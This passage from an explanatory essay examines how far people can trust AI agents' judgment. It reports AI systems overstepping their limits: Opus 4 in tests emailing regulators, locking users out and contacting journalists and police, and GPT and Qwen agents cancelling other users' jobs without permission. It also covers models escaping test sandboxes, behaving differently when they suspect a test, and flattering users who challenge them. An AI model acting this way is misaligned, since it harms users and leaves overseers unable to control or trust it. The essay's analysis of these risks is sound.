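The match shows where the seeds came from, but showing that the curves are safe takes a further argument. About twice as many strings meet the known conditions as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones, so the NSA might have had some choice. Even if it could pick any second in two years and any of 16 candidates each time, it would have had only about a billion options. A method that two cryptographers had described for getting a curve from a hypothetical weak class needed about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules out that method. Readers can check this reasoning, but they have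 to follow an argument as well as run a program.

### A standard for choices nobody can check

Suppose a company tells an AI agent not to touch its live database. While working on something else, the agent concludes that a small change to the database would prevent a serious failure that night. The company's engineers are asleep, and they have no program that would show whether the agent is right.

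The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, and uses to train its Claude models, says that Claude should be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence they have, even if it believes that it knows better. The constitution acknowledges that Claude may in fact know better, and that people might agree if they had seen the same evidence. But they haven't seen it, so by this standard the agent should warn the engineers as clearly as it can and leave the database alone.

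Here the model has, or seems to have, information that the engineers lack. This is the reverse of Meehl's broken-leg example, in which the person knows something that the formula doesn't take into account. The engineers can't tell a model that is right from one that is mistaken, or from one whose training has given it bad aims, because all three could sound equally sure. A rule that let the model break its instructions only when it was right wouldn't help them, since a mistaken model would also conclude that the rule applied.

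Under the constitution, Claude can object openly and can refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong. It should not express disagreement through deception, sabotage, or resistance to being shut down or retrained. If its aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone, including the model, knowing.

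The word "rightly" matters because people could trust a model for poor reasons, such as its politeness or the fact that they have never caught it doing anything wrong. The standard describes what Anthropic wants from Claude, and whether Claude meets it has to be tested.

### When a model reports its user

The hardest case for this standard is a model that acts against its user for the good of other people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's safety and abilities, describes tests in which this happened. Testers gave the model the role of an agent at an imaginary company, access to tools such as email, and instructions to act boldly or take initiative. They then let it find evidence of serious wrongdoing. In one scenario, the company seemed to be falsifying data from a drug trial, and the model emailed regulators without asking anyone. In such situations,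 it also sometimes locked users out of their systems or wrote to journalists and the police.

Anthropic had not intended this behaviour. Earlier models had also shown it, but less readily. The system card said that such reporting might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information, and it advised users to be careful with instructions of this kind.

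These tests show what the model could do when it had the tools, strong encouragement and damning documents, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do the same in ordinary work. They also reveal little about the model's judgment, because the testers wrote the documents to look like evidence of a crime. To measure judgment, the testers would need to include innocent companies whose records looked suspicious and count how often the model accused them.

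That count matters because serious crimes are rare, so false reports could easily outnumber correct ones, as with Horizon's shortfalls. If one office task in 10,000 involves serious fraud, and AI agents recognise 90% of the frauds but mistake one honest task in 1,000 for fraud, about eleven in twelve of their reports will accuse innocent people.

### The case for restraint and what it costs

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude, at least for now, to basically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do a lot of harm, and society has no arrangements for dealing with reports from AI. If someone with the authority to do so has set up a channel, such as a company's compliance office, for a certain kind of concern, Claude may use it.

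The constitution also describes how Claude's position differs from a human employee's. Claude often can't confirm who it is talking to, or take a few days to ask a colleague's advice. People may feed it false evidence, for example to make it accuse a rival. And because every copy of a model is the same, thousands of copies are likely to make the same mistake. A model that is too suspicious could therefore harm a few clients of every company that uses it, which is more than one accountant with the same fault would harm.

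Another argument for restraint is that if one company's models reported their users, fraudsters would switch to another company's models or stop sharing incriminating files. Honest users would take fewer precautions and would suffer most of the false accusations. The benefit to the public could therefore shrink while the harm remained.

One objection to this policy is that it forbids some good acts. Suppose the drug-trial data are false, everyone with access to them is in on the fraud, and patients will die. A human employee who went to the regulator would deserve praise, and in many countries the law would protect her. A model that follows the constitution can refuse to help and explain why, but the fraudsters can then finish the work themselves. The constitution calls the policy a departure from how an exemplary professional would behave. It also accepts, more generally, that a model which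 never acts against human oversight won't do so even when that would be right.

The strength of the objection depends partly on how often models' reports would be wrong, which nobody knows. Restraint would be easy to defend if eleven reports out of twelve were wrong, but hard to justify if only one in twelve were wrong and a human official read each report before anyone acted on it. The error rate could be measured with a method like the one Meehl proposed for clinicians' hunches. Companies that agreed to take part could let a model record the cases it would have reported, and independent investigators could then establish how many were genuine. The record would also have to include cases that the model missed.

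Restraint lets users trust a model with their documents, but the people a dishonest user harms gain nothing from that trust. The same conflict appeared in the surveys about self-driving cars, where buyers preferred a car that protected its passengers. A company that sells AI models to businesses has a commercial reason to side with the user, whatever the merits of its other reasons.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, reaches nearly the same result in a different way. The version at the end of 2025 allowed a model to pursue only goals that followed from the document itself and from legitimate instructions, with OpenAI's rules taking priority over developers' instructions, and developers' instructions over users'. This ruled out, for example, enforcing law or morality through whistleblowing or vigilantism, though the model could still refuse to help with a crime.

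In practice, the difference is small for someone using either company's model, since neither model should contact the police without telling her. The two documents differ more in what might change the policy. Anthropic presents its rule as a judgment about present conditions, so better evidence that Claude is reliable and the existence of suitable institutions would be reasons to relax it. In the Model Spec, the ban follows from a general principle about where a model's goals may come from, which would still apply to a more reliable model.

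### What models do when users object

Users who doubt a model's answer often tell it so. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* examines how 14 models, the newest from early 2026, responded to such challenges in 32,340 short conversations. In each one, a model answered a question, received a scripted challenge, and replied. The challenges ranged from mild doubt to "That's completely false", and some questioned the model's competence or its right to give advice.

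The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. The tone of a reply was a poor guide to which of these the model had done. The models reassured, praised or otherwise sided with the user in 85% of replies. They apologised in 33%, but kept the claim they were apologising for in 59% of those, so a user who reads an apology as a correction will often be mistaken.

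The models also differed greatly. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. When users challenged advice, the models often referred them to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer. They did so in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% about legal advice, but only 6% about facts.

The study did not score whether the models' original claims were right, so it does not show that the models that stood firm were better. A model that never backs down is as little help as one that always does. The study used another AI model to classify the replies. That model agreed with a human expert about what had happened to the claim in 71% of a sample, which is about as often as two human experts agreed with each other.

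The scripted challenges contained no new facts, so they gave a model no new reason to change its answer. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked only whether they were sure, which lowered their accuracy. If a model gives up right answers as easily as wrong ones, its change of answer is no better evidence for the user's view than a sycophantic assistant's agreement. A user will learn more by giving the model her reason, such as the Thursday market, and seeing whether its reply addresses that reason and offers something she can check.

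### One agent for everyone or one each

A model that serves its own user faithfully may still contribute to a bad result for a group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated settings in which people had to share something scarce. In one version, a single AI agent, the coordinator, acted for everybody. In another, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could send one another messages. For Claude Opus 5, the results in three of the settings were:

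| | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic | 85% | 70% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. The third row covers only the scenarios in which the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. It shows the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who was displaced. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

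The teams had bigger problems than selfishness. In the largest computing teams, most agents never did anything. Among Claude Sonnet 5's agents, 66% acted at some point in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, when the facts about a patient came from several calls and Opus 5's team failed to book that patient in time, some agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of cases. In the personal assistant setting, someone almost always sent the special request to the ordering agent, but that agent often placed the order before reading it.

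In the computing setting, agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or cut back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Cancelling one researcher's job might therefore have helped the group, although nobody had agreed to it and the agents didn't know the values that Paliskara and colleagues had assigned to the jobs.

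These simulations have an advantage over most evidence about collective benefit, because the researchers could run the same scenario with and without a coordinator. But the results also depend on how the researchers set up the scenarios. They chose settings where people's requests conflicted and compromise would help, and they used AI to help write the scenarios. The gap between teams with and without a coordinator could also change. When the researchers told every agent at the clinic to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and book before ending the call, Opus 5's teams succeeded in 95% of cases across all the scenarios, compared with 84% for the coordinator. A rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages also fixed many of the failed group bookings.

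A single coordinator isn't necessarily better outside a simulation, because everyone has to accept how it weighs their interests and a fault in it affects them all. But a user can't infer from her own agent's loyalty that she or anyone else will do well when other people have loyal agents too.

### What tests and audits can show

Before releasing a model, developers put it in staged situations, often thousands of times, and count how often it misbehaves. This has some advantages over studying people. Testers can repeat a situation with only one detail changed to see whether it affects the model's behaviour, and they can stage events that would be too dangerous to wait for. Because all copies of a model are the same, findings about one apply to the others in the same conditions. Tests of Opus 4, for example, allowed Anthropic to warn users about a behaviour that few of them would have predicted.

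Outside auditors have less reason than the developer to want a good result, and they test scenarios that the developer didn't think of or train against. However, they usually depend on the developer for access, and the model they examine may differ slightly from the version people later use.

Neither kind of tester can easily rule out rare failures. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a set of 1,000 tests will miss it 99 times out of 100. At ten million tasks a day, the model will do it about 100 times a day. Test conditions can also fail. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents being tested broke into real computer systems outside the test.

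A more basic difficulty is evaluation awareness, when a model recognizes that it may be in a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

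Suppose a model identifies 96 of 100 staged cases as likely tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in two of the other four. The testers will report a failure rate of 2%, but users will see a rate of about 50% if the model doesn't mistake ordinary use for a test. The testers could analyze the two groups separately, but they would then have only four cases from which to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

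The institute's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can raise the possibility of a test without being convinced, and it may act the same way whatever it concludes. If a model suspected a test just as often in real use, it might behave well there for that reason. Testers need to know whether the model can tell tests from real use, and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

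Better test results are harder to interpret when a model may suspect that it is being tested. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic trained the model to respect such limits. However, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

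Testers can compare a model's choices when its written reasoning mentions a possible test with its choices when it doesn't, though the reasoning may leave the suspicion out. They can also build scenarios from records of real work, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Records of ordinary use avoid staging altogether, if users consent and someone independent reviews a random sample. Reviewers would still have to work out whether each surprising choice was right, and for many they would have no tool that checks the answer as Lean checks a proof.
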